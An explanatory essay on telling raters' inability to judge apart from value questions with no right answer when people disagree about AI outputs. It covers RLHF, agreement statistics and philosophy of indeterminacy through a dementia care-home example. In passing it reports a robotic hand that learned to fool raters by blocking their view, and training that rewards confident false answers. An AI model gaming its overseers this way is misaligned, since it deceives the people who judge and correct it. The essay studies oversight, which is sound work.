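# Telling an overseer's inability to judge from the absence of a right answer when people disagree about AI outputs

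## Why raters of AI outputs disagree and why the cause matters

Developers of chatbots and other AI systems use human judgments to train and check their systems. Raters, also called annotators or labellers, supply these judgments by reading what a system has written and labelling it, scoring it, or choosing the better of two versions. They often disagree, sometimes because one of them has missed something that a better-informed reader would have caught. In other cases, they all understand the matter well but disagree about values, and the question arguably has no single right answer. A developer needs to know which has happened because the two cases call for nearly opposite responses, but the recorded votes may look the same in both.

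### How ratings become training

The usual method for turning ratings into model behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Much later work follows the pattern OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, which OpenAI used to teach a language model to follow instructions. The contractors also ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

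OpenAI used these comparisons, known as preference data, to train a second model, called a reward model, that takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single score. Training adjusts the reward model until the output that raters preferred tends to get the higher score. This method assumes that the difference between two outputs' scores determines the odds that a rater would choose one over the other (the Bradley-Terry model). Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. At this stage the reward model's prediction of human approval replaces the raters' own judgments, and a single score can't show that the raters disagreed.

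Developers have since added other methods. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, they can train on that check directly, as Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They still rely on preference data for qualities that are hard to write down. AI models now supply many of the comparisons for less than a cent each, while a human comparison costs from one dollar to more than ten. Lambert still expects that AI comparisons will never replace human data entirely.

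Even trained raters often disagree. OpenAI screened its contractors, trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat room, and they agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI considered this rate high for so complex a task. A second group, hired without the screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. People who know the task well also disagree. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that its researchers agreed on about 80% of the easiest comparisons between summaries and about 65% of the hardest. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports significant disagreement even among raters who understood the task in a similar way and were trying to be consistent.

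Some outputs are hard to judge, such as code that the rater could not have written and cannot fully follow. Researchers call the problem of supervising AI systems that produce such outputs scalable oversight. It concerns every overseer, meaning anyone whose judgments train, correct or approve an AI system, though raters are the most common case. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which people checked machine-written summaries with no time limit and still missed over half of the critical errors. One proposed remedy is to split a hard task into parts that a person can check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls it unclear whether such proposals work for loosely defined research tasks, and according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated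 AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using one in production.

### One split, two explanations

Suppose a user's mother has dementia and has always said she wants to stay in her own home. The user asks a chatbot whether to move her into care anyway, and the chatbot produces two answers. Answer A gives most weight to the mother's wishes and suggests more help at home. Answer B gives most weight to her safety and recommends the move. Of 20 raters who read both answers, 12 prefer B and 8 prefer A.

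In version one of this example, the user has mentioned that her mother became far more confused over the past few days. Answer B explains fluently that dementia normally progresses this way, that the mother will not improve, and that she can no longer live at home safely. This is a medical error, because a sharp decline within days suggests delirium, an acute confusion that an infection or a new medicine can set off and that doctors can often treat. Most raters miss the error, including several of the 8 who chose A, who liked its tone and were right by luck. A specialist in elderly care would see that B is the worse answer, since it urges a lasting decision based on a false premise.

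In the second version, the decline has been slow, a doctor has assessed it, and both answers describe the risks correctly. All 20 raters accept the same facts. Twelve think the danger of a serious injury outweighs the mother's wish, and eight think it does not.

Version one is a case of *evaluative incapacity*: a right verdict exists, but the overseer lacks the time, attention, knowledge or skill to reach it. Version two is a case of *value indeterminacy*: a value question has no right verdict, however well placed the judge is. Philosophers dispute when, if ever, this occurs, and agreement on the facts does not prove it, so it is assumed in the example. Both problems can occur in the same case. If somebody corrected the medical passage in version one and kept the advice, the same raters might well then disagree about safety and wishes.

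Raters may also disagree because they have answered different questions. *Underspecification* means that people can reasonably read a question, prompt or rule in several ways. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. If raters have read the word differently, the developer should rewrite the question, but if they hold different values, it may make sense to adapt the model to different users. The material being rated can also lack information that raters need. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of posts that contain a reclaimed slur. Whether such a post is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which a rater who sees only the text cannot know.

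Missing information of this sort has a measurable effect on disagreement among experts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed a benchmark in which physicians grade AI answers about health. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when more information could have reduced the uncertainty, but almost unchanged (1.01 times) when the medical question was itself ambiguous. This result supports only limited conclusions, because reducible uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation and most of the rest remained unexplained. The ambiguity was also medical, which is different from a conflict of values.

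In *stable disagreement*, each person gives the same verdict when asked again, but the verdicts differ between people. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes random disagreement, which comes from passing states such as fatigue, from systematic disagreement, which comes from unclear guidelines or a rater's lasting biases. Stability alone does not show why raters disagree, and it can occur without a real difference in values. A rater who does not know the signs of delirium will overlook them each time, and one who takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will probably keep doing so.

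*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) offers a different classification, based on a review of 132 publications and interviews with 10 members of annotation teams. It identifies five sources of annotation problems: error, ambiguous instructions, data that contain too little information, subjectivity, and raters who do not belong to the intended population. It defines error as a failure to follow instructions, which covers tired and careless raters but not a conscientious rater who follows every instruction and has never heard of delirium. That rater may be the more important case for the oversight of capable AI systems.

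### Measuring agreement

Annotation teams usually sum up disagreement in a single figure. Raw percentages flatter the raters, because two people who guess will agree some of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Suppose two raters each mark the same 100 chatbot answers as acceptable or unacceptable:

| | Rater 2: acceptable | Rater 2: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: acceptable | 50 | 10 | 60 |
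| Rater 1: unacceptable | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 70 answers, so observed agreement is 0.70. If each had handed out the same number of verdicts at random, they would have agreed on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 of the answers. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was achievable beyond chance:

κ = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.35

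The raters in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* agreed with each other on about 73% of two-way comparisons, where guessing would yield 50%. This gives a kappa of roughly 0.46, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

*Krippendorff's alpha* does the same job for any number of raters and is calculated from disagreement: α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). For example, suppose all 20 raters have judged two comparisons, the care-home one (12 for B, 8 for A) and an easy one on which everyone chose A. Twenty raters form 190 pairs. On the care-home comparison, 12 × 8 = 96 of those pairs disagree, or 50.5%, and on the easy one none do, so the observed disagreement averages 25.3%. The expected disagreement is the chance that two votes drawn at random from all 40 (28 for A, 12 for B) differ. They differ in 336 of 780 possible draws,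 or 43.1%, so α = 1 − 0.253 / 0.431 = 0.41.

Had all 20 raters chosen B on the easy pair, the pooled votes would have stood at 32 to 8 and alpha would have come out at 0.23, although nobody had changed a vote on the care-home question. Alpha and kappa describe a batch of answers. For a single question, researchers can use *label entropy*, which measures how evenly the votes are spread. If p is the share of votes that each option received, the entropy is the sum of −p × log₂ p over the options. For the 12–8 split:

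H = 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.97 bits

With two options, a unanimous vote has an entropy of 0, a 19-to-1 vote has 0.29, and an even split has 1.

The entropy is 0.97 in both versions of the care-home example, so no formula that uses only the votes can tell them apart. High agreement doesn't guarantee quality either. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that was trained to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the raters and the object, because the raters saw a flat image and could not tell this from reaching for it. Raters who all share such a blind spot can agree perfectly. The people Harvey and colleagues interviewed knew that agreement does not establish correctness, but they often pursued it anyway because outsiders expect it. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, argues that kappa-type measures reward teams for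 removing dissenting raters. That is a fair criticism in version two. In version one, the dissenters include the only people who noticed the mistake, but a team that kept every vote out of respect for diversity would still not know which ones to trust.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

According to Lambert, whether to treat disagreement between raters as noise or as a signal is an open question in the field. A developer who applies either policy to every disagreement will get some of them wrong.

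Suppose the developer mistakes version one for a clash of values. It concludes that reasonable people differ about care homes and keeps both answers as legitimate. It might even train the chatbot to reproduce the spread of opinion, and then about six in ten users in the daughter's position would read that a possibly treatable confusion is permanent. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the preference for fluent wrong answers among the common faults of preference data and recommends fact-checking and expert raters, but a developer who thinks the raters disagree about values has no reason to use either. The mistake can also affect answers to other questions. Casper and colleagues point out that the reward model learns what people approve of, which is not always what is good, so training favours whatever wins approval, including a confident tone in a false answer.

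Now suppose the developer mistakes the disagreement in version two for a failure of competence and buys 20 more ratings on each of 1,000 such questions. At $1 to $10 per rating, this costs $20,000 to $200,000, and if the raters understood the facts the first time, the new votes will probably split much as the old ones did. The developer then goes with the majority and labels B correct. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns of this result, in which several acceptable answers collapse into a single target. The chatbot will tell every family in this position that safety comes first, as confidently as it would state a medical fact, and its answers won't reflect the view of 8 in 20 raters.

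Treating disagreement as error also harms the raters. Harvey and colleagues describe a 2025 study of annotation managers who often treated low agreement as error, rejected the work of large numbers of people and declined to pay them. Munir and colleagues report that the threat of non-payment leads some raters to suppress their own judgment and guess what the client wants. The next batch of data will then show more agreement than the raters actually have, and a developer checking it for real differences in values will find fewer signs of them.

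## What it means for a value question to have no right answer

The second version of the care-home example, in which 20 raters accepted the same facts and still split 12 to 8 in favour of moving the mother, assumed that neither verdict was right. Philosophers who defend claims of this kind mean different things by them. They may mean that the word at issue is vague, that the two options can't be compared on any scale, that each verdict is right by the standards of the person who gives it, or that perfectly informed people might still reach different conclusions. The differences matter in practice because a written definition can settle a question about a vague word, but it may not help the daughter who has to decide where her mother will live.

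### Words with blurred edges

Suppose raters must mark chatbot answers about locks as harmful or harmless. A short history of the lock is harmless, and a step-by-step guide to getting through a particular neighbour's front door is harmful. Between these two could be a long series of answers, each slightly more detailed than the last. Somewhere in the middle raters will hesitate, even if they know exactly what the text says and who will read it. This is vagueness, and the answers in the middle are borderline cases. Vagueness differs from underspecification, in which one rater takes "harmful" to mean "offensive" and another takes it to mean "dangerous". Raters who agree that it means "dangerous" can still find no clear boundary between answers that are dangerous and answers that are not.

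In *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, Broome (1997) called supervaluation theory the most widely held theory of vagueness. Under this theory, a statement containing a vague word is true if it is true on every acceptable precise definition of the word, false if it is false on every one, and neither if the definitions disagree. Some acceptable definitions of "harmful" would cover a borderline answer about locks and others would not, so the statement that this answer is harmful is neither true nor false. A developer can write any of these definitions into the guidelines without getting the meaning of the word wrong.

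Epistemicists hold that even borderline cases have a right answer. As Wright (1995) explains in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, they think the line between bald and not bald is completely sharp, and vagueness is a kind of ignorance. Williamson (1996), in *Wright on the epistemic conception of vagueness*, holds that a borderline statement is true or false but that we cannot know which, because understanding a word does not reveal exactly where it applies. This view keeps the rule of ordinary logic that every statement is true or false. It also implies that somewhere in the series about locks, a single added detail turns a harmless answer into a harmful one, and that nobody could find out which detail. Broome, writing about colours, does not believe that redness has an undetectable boundary.

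For people who use the ratings, this dispute matters less than it may seem. If epistemicists are right, raters who can't settle a borderline case have missed a verdict that exists. This resembles evaluative incapacity, except that no amount of time, training or expertise would help them. On either theory, a developer would waste money by hiring better raters to settle such a case. An experiment on raters probably could not decide between the theories either, because we would expect well-placed judges to keep hesitating over the same cases under both.

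### Options that do not line up

Chang (2002) asks in *The Possibility of Parity* whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. The care-home dispute looks more like this question than like a dispute about exactly where a word applies. Each man was better in some respects of creativity, and there is no obvious way to say who was more creative overall. Philosophers use the *small-improvement argument* to rule out the conclusion that the two were about equal.

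Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, illustrates the argument with a choice of dessert. You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and find neither tastier than the other. Adding whipped cream makes the pie tastier, but you still don't find it tastier than the sorbet. If the sorbet and the plain pie had been equally tasty, the cream should have made the pie tastier than the sorbet.

The same reasoning applies to the chatbot's answers. Let A be the answer that favours staying at home and B the answer that favours the move. Let A+ be a copy of A with the phone number of a good local home-care service added. A careful judge compares them as advice to this daughter:

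1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Suppose A and B were equally good. Anything better than A would then be better than B, so A+ would be better than B. This contradicts step 3, so A and B are not equally good.
5. Therefore A is not better than B, not worse than B, and not equally good.

The judge must compare the answers in the same respect throughout. Chang calls this respect the covering consideration. Otherwise the phone number might improve an answer in a respect that was never at issue. The improvement must also be large enough for the judge to be sure of it. Chang traces the first version of the argument to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa in 1974, and she cites experimental work suggesting that people do make such judgments.

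The argument rules out three relations but does not establish how A and B do relate. Chang's 2002 article sets out the main positions on such cases:

| View | Is A better, is B better, or are they equally good? | Are A and B comparable? |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | One of these is true, though perhaps nobody can know which | Yes |
| Incomparability | All three are false | No |
| Vagueness | There is no determinate answer | Yes |
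| Parity | All three are false | Yes, through a fourth relation |

Parity is Chang's own proposal. To show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, she uses a *chaining argument*. She starts with an artist so poor that Mozart is plainly more creative, then improves the artist in small steps until he reaches Michelangelo's level. If a small improvement cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. This resembles the ancient puzzle in which a heap that loses one grain is still a heap, so by repetition a single grain should be a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the chaining argument relies on vagueness in the same way, because "is comparable with" is vague. Chang anticipated this objection and argued that the phrase is not vague, but Elson thinks her defence fails.

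An epistemicist can reject the small-improvement argument earlier, at steps 1 and 3. Perhaps A is somewhat worse than B, the phone number doesn't close the gap, and the judge has mistaken her failure to see this for a fact about the answers. Chang replies in *Hard Choices* that some judgments leave little room for such ignorance. For example, your own verdict settles, within a margin of error, whether a week of severe pain would be worse for you than a year of moderate headache. For other questions, Chang appeals to practical certainty, or being sure enough to act. You can be sure enough that you turned off the kitchen lights not to go back and check, but you would need to be much surer that you had not left a baby in a parked car.

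Chang accepts that high stakes make practical certainty harder to reach, which weakens her reply in the high-stakes cases where overseers would most like to use it. No rater has special authority over what is best for a stranger's mother, and the decision is grave. A judge who can't rank A+ and B should take seriously that she may have missed something.

Broome agrees that such options do not fall into a single ranking but attributes this to vagueness, this time in the phrase "better than". He considers a government choosing whether to preserve a rainforest or exploit it. Suppose that exploitation is better if the economic benefits are enormous and preservation is better if they are minute. Somewhere in between, there may be a zone with no determinate answer. Under *hard indeterminacy*, the statements "exploitation is better" and "preservation is better" are both false in that zone. Under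 *soft indeterminacy*, each is neither true nor false.

His argument concerns the edge of the zone. If the indeterminacy were hard and the edge were blurred, then at some level of benefit it would be false that preservation was better but not false that exploitation was better. Broome thinks this difference alone would make exploitation better, a claim he calls the *collapsing principle*. He supports it with the custom of naming Canberra's suburbs after great Australians. Suppose Wye and Exe are the two candidates for the next suburb. If the claim that Wye was the greater Australian is false, while the same claim about Exe is not, the suburb should clearly be named after Exe.

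So a hard zone cannot have blurred edges. Exploitation would stop being better at some exact sum of money, which Broome finds implausible because nobody could detect the point. He concludes that the indeterminacy is soft. His own view also contains a sharp line, where "exploitation is better" stops being true. He admits that this is paradoxical but considers it less bad than the alternative. Other philosophers have since proposed counterexamples to the collapsing principle.

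If Broome is right, it is neither true nor false that A+ is better than B, so the small-improvement argument gives no reason to believe in a fourth relation. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang accepts that the argument alone is compatible with vagueness, and she acknowledges that most philosophers writing on the subject explain hard cases by some form of indeterminacy. She replies that settling a hard case by decree differs from settling a vague one. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can decide to call him bald and the question is closed. Someone torn between investment banking and interior design can declare banking the better career, but whether it really is better remains as open as before. Chang calls this open question a *resolutional remainder*.

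Her distinction matters for rating guidelines. A rule that safety always outranks an elderly person's wishes might make the care-home labels almost unanimous, but it would not settle whether the daughter ought to move her mother. The contrast with vagueness is less clear for a word like "harmful". The developer's definition determines what its chatbot will refuse to write, and people who dislike the result won't consider the question settled.

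### Verdicts that depend on the judge's standards

If the two care-home answers are incomparable, on a par or softly indeterminate, none of the 20 raters says anything true by calling one of them better. A relativist thinks that all 20 may be right. Wright, in *Intuitionism, Realism, Relativism and Rhubarb*, imagines that Williamson finds stewed rhubarb delicious and that he himself finds it disagreeable. They genuinely disagree, but trying to settle the matter seems pointless. Kölbel (2004), in *Faultless disagreement*, defines such a case as one where a thinker believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. He lists moral value among the possible topics but draws most of his examples from taste, where he thinks the intuition is strongest.

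*Alternatives to Relativism* gives a short proof that shows why the idea is hard to make coherent. Suppose Ann judges that the mother should move, Ben judges that this is not so, and neither is at fault. If it is true that she should move, Ben has judged something untrue and is at fault, which contradicts the assumption. So it can't be true. But then Ann has judged something untrue and is at fault, so one of them must be mistaken.

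Relativists avoid this problem by denying that truth is the same for everyone. The claim that the mother should move may be true relative to standards that put safety first and false relative to standards that put her wishes first, and a judge is mistaken only if her verdict is false by her own standards. Wright (2021) writes in *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism, and Faultless Disagreement* that most theorists have come to reject faultless disagreement as incoherent, with relativists and himself as the significant exceptions.

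Even a relativist can say that a rater fails by her own standards if she puts safety first but overlooks evidence that this particular home is dangerous. But relativism is harder to accept for moral questions than for rhubarb. Ben probably thinks that Ann's advice would wrong the mother, and he would not take that back if he learned that Ann has different standards. A developer who adopted relativism would also have to decide whose standards should govern the answer, since the rater, the user and the mother may all have different ones.

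### What ideal judges would conclude

Another approach is to consider what people would value after ideal reflection. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* examines *idealizing subjectivism*, the view that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) had applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole, as a goal for a very powerful AI. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, describes an AI that does what existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments and knew themselves perfectly. The AI would follow these wishes only to the extent that most people, idealised in this way, would predictably want the same things. Nearly everyone might agree that they did not want to be turned into paperclips, but they might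 agree on little else.

If a verdict is right because ideal judges would converge on it, a question on which they would not converge has no right verdict. Convergence can also fail within one person. Yudkowsky uses *spread* for cases in which a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable or random, so that several outcomes are probable. He uses *muddle* for self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if she got one but would complain if she did not. The daughter may be in a similar position. If she moves her mother, she will feel that she has betrayed her, and if she does not, she will blame herself for the first fall.

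Another difficulty is that a person can be idealised in many ways. The daughter's ideal self might have read every study of falls among the elderly, or worked for a year as a carer, or done both in either order. These procedures could lead to different verdicts, and she would need some of the values she was trying to discover in order to choose between them. Carlsmith lists circularity and indeterminacy among the problems of idealizing subjectivism, and concludes that the view can't supply a privileged and authoritative standard, especially without strong empirical assumptions. People can still make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and they can choose how much authority to give to the results of various processes.

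Experiments that give raters more time or information are processes of this kind. If raters still disagree afterwards, a different process might have led them to agree.

### Cognitive command

Crispin Wright's *Truth and Objectivity* (1992) ties the question to observable disagreements. A subject has *cognitive command* if we can know in advance that any disagreement in it involves a cognitive shortcoming in at least one of the parties, such as missing information, distraction, faulty reasoning or prejudice. Wright makes exceptions for disagreements explained by vagueness or by people demanding different amounts of evidence before they commit themselves. If two diners add up the same bill and get different totals, at least one has misread or miscalculated something, but people who disagree about whether rhubarb tastes good need not have made any such mistake.

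These shortcomings are very close to evaluative incapacity, such as the raters' ignorance of delirium in version one of the care-home example. In version two, an investigator could look for a similar failing among the 12 or the 8. If she found none in either group, she would have some reason to doubt that questions of this kind have cognitive command.

Such a search depends on how a shortcoming is defined. In *Realism, Pure and Simple?* (1994), a reply to Williamson, Wright reports the charge that the condition can be trivialised, because one can always say that the losing side failed to appreciate the force of the evidence, and then every subject passes. An overseer may be similarly tempted to say that the 12 are "insensitive to the mother's dignity", which presupposes that the 8 are right. By contrast, anyone can check whether a rater knows the signs of delirium without first deciding which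 answer is better. Only failings that an investigator can identify independently of the verdict can help to show why raters disagree.

Even if nobody in a disagreement is at fault, the question may also still have a right answer. Somebody may reason carefully from good evidence and, through bad luck, arrive at a false belief. Davis, in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, discusses divergentism, the view that two people may have all the relevant information, share the same standards and commit no epistemic fault, yet only one of them is right. Wright once argued for this view and later abandoned it. If divergentism is correct, there might be a right verdict on the care home even if an investigator found no shortcoming in any of the 20 raters.

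### Whether "no right answer" needs its own argument

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that people move too easily from doubt to indeterminacy. *Objectivity and Truth* (Dworkin 1996) argues that no one can dismiss moral truth from a neutral position outside morality, because the claim that a moral question has no right answer is itself a moral claim. Someone who has weighed both sides and can't decide has reason to say that she is uncertain. If she says that there is no right answer, she takes a further position and needs to argue for it. Dworkin's earlier *No Right Answer?* takes a similar position on law, rejecting attempts to show that hard legal cases lack right answers by pointing to vague terms, legal positivism (roughly, the theory that law depends on what people have laid down) or controversy among lawyers.

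On this view, a developer takes a position by labeling the care-home question "contested" and training a chatbot to present both options as acceptable. The developer has judged that neither option would wrong the mother, and someone who believes she has a right to stay in her home will dispute that.

Dworkin's objection doesn't refute indeterminacy. The small-improvement argument is the kind of argument he asks for, because it gives a specific reason to think that two specific options have no ranking. *On Being in a Quandary* (Wright, 2001) proposes a less committal, broadly epistemic conception of indeterminacy, which ties it to the limits of our knowledge and is meant to help with both vagueness and relativism. But a 12–8 vote gives no reason to think a question is indeterminate in either sense, so a developer who has only the vote should say that the answer is unknown.

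People have often cited disagreement as an argument against moral truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who observed that one person thinks bad what another thinks good and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. The view he rejected resembles what philosophers now call moral realism, the view that moral questions have answers that do not depend on what anyone thinks.

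Enoch (2009), in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism?*, examines several versions of the argument that moral disagreement undermines realism. He dismisses some and treats others as challenges realists should be able to meet. Some do pose a serious challenge, but he finds that disagreement plays a relatively minor role in them. He concludes that arguments from moral disagreement itself have "almost no weight" against realism, though he allows that there may be versions he has not considered.

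Enoch's conclusion is about whether moral truths exist, so we may still be able to learn what causes a particular split among raters. If the 12 and the 8 still disagree after someone corrects every factual mistake, those mistakes can't be the cause of the remaining disagreement. A realist can accept this and still hold that one group gives safety the wrong weight.

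## What a test can and cannot show

A developer can correct the raters' factual mistakes and ask them again. Suppose a specialist in elderly care briefs the 20 raters from the care-home example on dementia and delirium, and they then judge the same two answers a second time. They still split 12 to 8 in favour of moving the mother. The developer might reason as follows:

1. If incapacity causes a disagreement, the disagreement shrinks when someone removes the incapacity.
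2. The briefing removed the incapacity.
3. The disagreement did not shrink.
4. Therefore incapacity was not the cause.
5. Therefore the question has no right answer.

If the three premises are true, an inability to judge did not cause the disagreement. The question may still have a right answer, because people can disagree for reasons other than an inability to judge or the lack of a right answer. The premises are also less certain than they seem.

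### Checking each step

Many practitioners accept something like premise 1. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or error, and holds that teams can generally resolve it by fixing the mistakes or clarifying the task. The paper treats disagreement that comes from raters' personal beliefs as "signal", which teams should keep and analyse.

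This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but help that reaches only some raters can increase disagreement. Suppose 19 of 20 raters miss the medical error and choose B, which gives an entropy of 0.29 bits. A briefing then teaches nine of them to recognise delirium, and the vote becomes 10 to 10, with an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two options. Disagreement has risen even though every rater who switched moved to the right answer. A developer therefore needs to know which way raters moved as well as how much they disagree.

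Developers rarely check premise 2, that the help worked. A team that hands out a briefing knows the raters received it, but not whether they understood or believed it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) presents two studies in which people judged the output of an AI system they knew was usually but not always right. It concludes that giving such judges meaningful assistance is "non-trivial".

The bias named in that paper's title is one reason help may fail. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) model a person who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. The more confident she is that an option is good, the more likely she is to perceive its failures as successes. They prove that, under certain conditions, she has some chance of settling on an inferior option at the start and never leaving it. Similarly, a rater who is sure that dementia explains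 the mother's decline might read a page about delirium as evidence of dementia.

The unchanged total in premise 3 can hide many changed votes. If five raters switch from B to A and five others switch from A to B, the vote is still 12 to 8. Raters also switch without any help. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) had 16 crowdworkers label the same contentious items twice, two weeks apart, and they repeated their own label only 74.2% of the time. At that rate, about five of the 20 raters would change their verdict with no briefing. The developer therefore needs a comparison group that answers twice without help. The developer also needs more than 20 people, because a 12 to 8 vote is compatible with about 39% to 78% of the wider population preferring B.

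Even when all three premises hold, the conclusion about incapacity applies only to what the help covered. The briefing explained delirium but not how well alarms and daily visits protect people with dementia who live at home. If both groups of raters are guessing about that, their disagreement may still come from ignorance.

The last step, from "incapacity was not the cause" to "there is no right answer", is the weakest. Raters who take "better" to mean "kinder" will still disagree with raters who take it to mean "safer to follow" after a medical briefing, because the briefing does not specify which meaning to use. Their disagreement may be stable even if the question has a right answer.

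Even a pure difference in values would not show that no right answer exists, since divergentists hold that one side may still be right. *An Alternative to Relativism* defends this view for "deep" moral disagreements, which would persist even under ideal epistemic conditions. Twenty raters with an hour's briefing are far from those conditions. Enoch suspects that arguments from disagreement are popular partly because people conflate several different ones. It is easy to do that here by assuming that a split that persisted after a briefing would persist under any conditions, and then that neither side is right.

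The reasoning can also become circular. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) points out that researchers take variation in labels as evidence that a task is subjective, but also rely on their assumptions about subjectivity to decide how much of that variation is real rather than error. A developer who has already decided that the care-home comparison is a question of values will probably not put much into the briefing, and will then find that it changed nothing.

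### When help produces agreement

Suppose instead that the raters discuss the case and 19 of them end up choosing A. This would not prove that the original split came from incapacity or that A is the right answer, because people can also converge by following each other. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) lists group think, anchoring and framing among the influences on the preferences people state, and cites work showing that people sometimes form a preference only when someone asks for it. If the raters form their preferences this way, a briefing that opens with the story of a fatal fall, or a fluent but false explanation, could push most of them towards B without teaching them anything.

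Raters who agree before getting any help can also be wrong. The Condorcet Jury Theorem assumes that each member of a group is more likely than not to be right, and that their errors are independent. Under those assumptions, if 21 raters each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 83% of the time, and a larger group will do better. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) notes that errors are often not independent in practice. If none of the 21 has heard of delirium, they will all make the same mistake, and adding a hundred more raters like them will not help. A team that offers help only on questions that split its raters will never find these errors, so it should also test some questions on which everyone agreed.

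### Combining help with a second asking

A developer can learn more by looking at two results together: whether each rater gives the same verdict when asked again without help, and whether raters disagree less when they get help.

| | Split shrinks with help | Split persists despite help |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater repeats the same verdict | Suggests a lasting gap in knowledge or skill, which the help filled. Leaves open whether raters learned something or deferred to the helper. | Suggests different values or different readings of the question. Leaves open whether the help was too weak and whether a right verdict exists. |
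| Raters change their verdicts | Suggests haste, inattention or the lack of a settled view. Leaves open whether the help informed raters or handed them an opinion. | Suggests guessing, unclear material or options that even a careful judge cannot rank. Leaves open which of these it is. |

Version one of the care-home example belongs in the top left if the briefing is good, because a rater who does not know the signs of delirium misses them twice and then spots them after the briefing. She may have learned something, or she may only be deferring to the specialist. The developer can check by showing her a new case that the briefing did not mention, such as confusion after a change of medicine, and seeing whether she notices the error.

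Version two belongs in the top right, but raters who interpret "better" differently also end up there, as do the raters of version one if they were poorly briefed.

We would expect the bottom left to include raters who hurried through 200 comparisons and did better with more time, as well as non-attitudes, where a rater who had no opinion picked one up from the briefing.

Indeterminacy can also appear in the bottom right. The judge who cannot rank A+ and B still has to choose one, and she may choose differently on another day. A developer who looks for value indeterminacy only among stable disagreements will miss the questions that every rater finds impossible to decide.

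The published scheme most similar to this table, from Abercrombie and colleagues, crosses each rater's stability with agreement between raters. They interpret disagreement between stable raters as a sign of differing but perhaps equally valid perspectives, and disagreement between unstable raters as a sign of ambiguity, difficulty or poor work. To check this, two researchers labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels had no significant relation to the agreement scores (p = 0.26), and they agreed poorly with each other (kappa between 0.02 and 0.47, depending on the task). The study was small, with 50 items for each of four tasks, but its results are a reason not to treat an item's cell in the table as proof of why raters disagree.

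The statistical model in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) helps explain why stable answers alone are limited evidence about why raters disagree. It treats a label as depending on five things: a shared truth, the rater's own departure from it on that item, a difficulty that affects everyone, the rater's general tendencies, and passing noise. Asking again helps isolate the passing noise. But a rater's own departure looks the same whether she cares more about safety or wrongly believes that the mother cannot recover. Help can separate these two cases, because correct information should change the false belief but not the value.

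### How far a result should shift the odds

None of the premises is certain, so a test result can only make one explanation more or less likely. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

Suppose that the developer considers only two explanations, indeterminacy and incapacity, and starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. It estimates that the split would persist after the briefing with probability 0.9 if the question is indeterminate. This is below 1 because raters might conform to each other even when there is no right answer. Under incapacity the probability is 0.3, because good briefings sometimes fail. If the split persists, the probability of indeterminacy becomes

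(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

Now suppose that the raters got a one-page leaflet that few of them read closely. Under incapacity, the split would then persist with probability 0.8, and the result is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

A 12 to 8 vote after the full briefing is fairly good evidence that there is no right answer, but the same vote after the leaflet is almost no evidence of that.

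Weak help is more informative when it succeeds than when it fails. If the split shrinks after the leaflet, the probability of indeterminacy falls from 0.5 to 0.33, because the chance of that result was 0.2 under incapacity and only 0.1 under indeterminacy. If the split shrinks after the full briefing instead, the probability falls to 0.125.

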